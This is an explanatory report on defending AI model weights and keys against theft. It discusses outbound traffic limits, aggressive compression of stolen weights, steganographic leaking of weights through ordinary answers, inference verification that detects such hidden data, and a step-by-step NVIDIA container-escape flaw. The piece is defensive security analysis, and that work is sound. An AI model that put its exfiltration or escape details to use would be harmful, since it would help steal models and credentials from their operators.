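A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. An attacker could copy it off the server in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or in about 13 days at 1 megabit per second.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
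|---|---|---|---|
| 405-billion-parameter model | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 75 days |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 36 hours |
| A file of access keys | 10 KB | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

Limiting the rate of outgoing traffic can give staff days to notice that a large model is being copied out, though it doesn't prevent theft. Anthropic announced limits it called preliminary in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 security controls. It expects eventually to set them so low that even an attacker deep in its systems would struggle to take the weights unnoticed. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also mentions rate-limited gateways as an option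 for some high-security data centres.

A text service can work within a tight limit on outbound traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. An average of 1 megabit per second could then serve 360,000 users, ignoring busy hours and network overhead. If each user also received one image a day, the same bandwidth could serve only about 7,000 users.

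*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes even stricter limits, which are possible because text compresses much better than weights. In its design, the most capable model sends only a few bits at a time to a weaker model, which writes the full answer for the user.

The limit on outbound data has to cover the whole site, because an intruder who controls 100 servers, each allowed to send 1 megabit per second, can send out the 70-billion-parameter model in about three hours.

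Compressing a model's weights makes them faster to steal. A thief can compress them more heavily than an inference engine can, because the engine needs weights it can use immediately, while the thief can spend time and money repairing a damaged copy. Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the nearest entry in a shared list. They then repaired the model with further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced to 1.15 bits per parameter scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. Brown and colleagues call this sixteen-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteen-fold.

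The results for larger models are less clear. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though the researchers gave it much less repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might still work after 160-fold compression, but they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not the model's performance, so the 22 hours in the table is plausible but unproven.

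No practical traffic limit can protect keys, because a key file is smaller than many ordinary answers. The attackers on the *InferD* decoy tried to send keys out inside a normal reply.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Weights can leave the same way, through a technique called steganography, which hides data inside something that looks normal. The intruder makes the server hide pieces of the model in its answers and collects them through customer accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

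T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (2.88 × 10¹³ bits), an attacker with 200,000 accounts, and answers in which a tenth of the data is hidden. For a text service that gives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion hidden bits a day, or 6,000 days for the whole model. The same calculation for other services gives:

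| What users receive | Uncompressed model | Model compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are rough estimates, and few attackers could run 200,000 convincing accounts. The chance of success depends heavily on how likely the operator is to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so an attacker who needs 188 days succeeds 83% of the time. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the success rate falls to 15%.

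An operator can also look for the hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly with random numbers, which the server generates from a starting value called a seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a method in which a separate server that knows the seed repeats the computation and checks which tokens the model should have produced. The two servers' results don't always match because of rounding differences, so the method estimates how likely each token was and flags those that an honest server would hardly ever produce.

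On a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. A theft that would have taken one day would then take more than 200 days, or about two weeks if the thief could also compress the weights fourteen-fold. The remaining capacity would still be more than enough for stealing keys. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which could mean very different numbers of alarms for staff to investigate.

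Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark that records in the weights when and where a particular copy was used. It survived a small amount of further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company work out which server the weights leaked from, but it can't prevent theft.

### Accounts and containers

Obsidian Security found that LiteLLM 1.88.0 still let an administrator run a program of their choice as root. Obsidian considers this a design trade-off and advises companies to treat gateway administrators as if they had full access to the machine. Running the gateway under an ordinary account makes it harder for an intruder to change other software or install something permanent, but it doesn't protect the keys and conversations that the gateway needs to operate.

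Most operators also run inference software in containers, which limit the files and processes a program can reach. All containers on a machine share its operating system, however, so a flaw in the software that sets them up can let a program escape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs:

1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host machine, outside the container.
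2. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts.
3. One such variable tells Linux to load an extra code library into a program. An attacker could set it to a library inside the image.
4. The helper loaded that library, so the attacker's code ran as root on the host.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 and affects versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz had disclosed a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. The danger is greatest in clouds where customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, because one customer could read the others' models and data. Someone who breaks into a running vLLM process couldn't use this flaw directly, since they would first have to get the host to start an image they had prepared. As of July 2025, CISA knew of no attacks that used it, according to MITRE.

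Containers are still worth using, because an intruder needs a second flaw to escape one. Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. A company that serves several customers from the same hardware should follow that advice.

### Separate credentials, signatures and pinned packages

Encrypting stored keys gives little protection if the decryption key is on the same machine. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but Obsidian Security found that an intruder who controls the gateway can read the value that decrypts them.

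The encryption does help against a thief who gets only the database. CVE-2026-42208, a LiteLLM flaw from April 2026, could let someone without an account query the database. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main list, according to the security vendor Penligent. The attacker immediately targeted client keys, provider credentials and environment settings, but Sysdig didn't see anyone use a stolen key.

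Since some keys will probably leak, each should be able to do as little as possible. The engine needs permission to read its model from storage but not to replace it, and a gateway's key for each provider can have a spending limit.

Signatures and pinned versions help ensure that the server starts with the right software and model. In March, pinning kept many LiteLLM users from installing the two malicious releases. LiteLLM has since adopted short-lived publishing keys, signed container images and version labels that nobody can move to a different image, according to Penligent. Signing does not protect against an attacker who controls the build process, because that process will put a valid signature on malicious code.

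None of the known compromises of Ray and LiteLLM involved a replaced model file, so the case for signing models rests more on reasoning than on experience. A signature would reveal that someone had changed a model in storage, for instance through the MLflow flaw. But neither a signature nor a safe file format helps if an intruder changes the weights after the engine has loaded them, as is possible through vLLM's /update_weights endpoint.

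### What hardware-protected computing can prove

A server normally encrypts data on disk and in transit, but has to decrypt it in memory to use it. Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor keeps encrypted and closed to other software, including the host's operating system. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, another NIST draft, demonstrate it with an encrypted model on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine. The model's owner releases the decryption key only after a check called attestation:

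1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware records measurements of its firmware, operating system and application. A measurement is a short code calculated from the software, and any change to the software produces a different code.
2. The processor signs the measurements with a key built into the hardware.
3. A verification service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.
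4. If they match, a key service sends the model's decryption key in a form that only the protected machine can read.
5. The machine decrypts the model inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

This protects the model from the cloud company's staff and from other customers. Someone who escapes from a container elsewhere on the host shouldn't be able to read the protected memory, even as root.

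Attestation proves which code started, but it doesn't prove that the code is free of flaws. Suppose a company approved vLLM 0.14.0, which contained the flaw that let a malicious video run code, for a video model. The measurements would match, and the key service would release the key. An attacker's video could then run code inside the protected environment, where the weights are already decrypted. The measurements would still look correct, because they describe the machine at start-up. Attestation is still a good way to enforce updates, because once the company learned of the flaw, it could remove 0.14.0 from the approved list, and no server running that version could get the key again.

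GPU protections are also incomplete. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that vendors' security promises exclude physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Some newer proposals are at an early stage. OPAQUE has published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

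### Standards for protecting weights since 2024

Much of the current work on protecting weights began with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that defined five security levels. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. A system at level 5 might withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

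That report is now mainly useful for its vocabulary, which later work has built on. RAND has since extended the framework to research insights, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should take responsibility for the labs' security rather than leave it to private companies.

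Anthropic's 2025 measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, and Anthropic wrote in its full report that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards specifically for AI data centre security. They recommend zero trust, which means checking every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network. They say this prevents theft of the model even if an attacker compromises one component. That claim is too strong, because an engine worker already has the weights in its memory.

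The most detailed plan is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which describes how to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in small, isolated enclaves that run only signed and tested code, and hardware would limit how much data can leave. Larger transfers would have to use encrypted disks.

However, the whole network around these enclaves would have no connection to the outside. This could suit a lab that uses its best model only for its own research. A company that sells access to its model over the internet couldn't adopt the design as it stands, because its servers have to accept requests from outside users.
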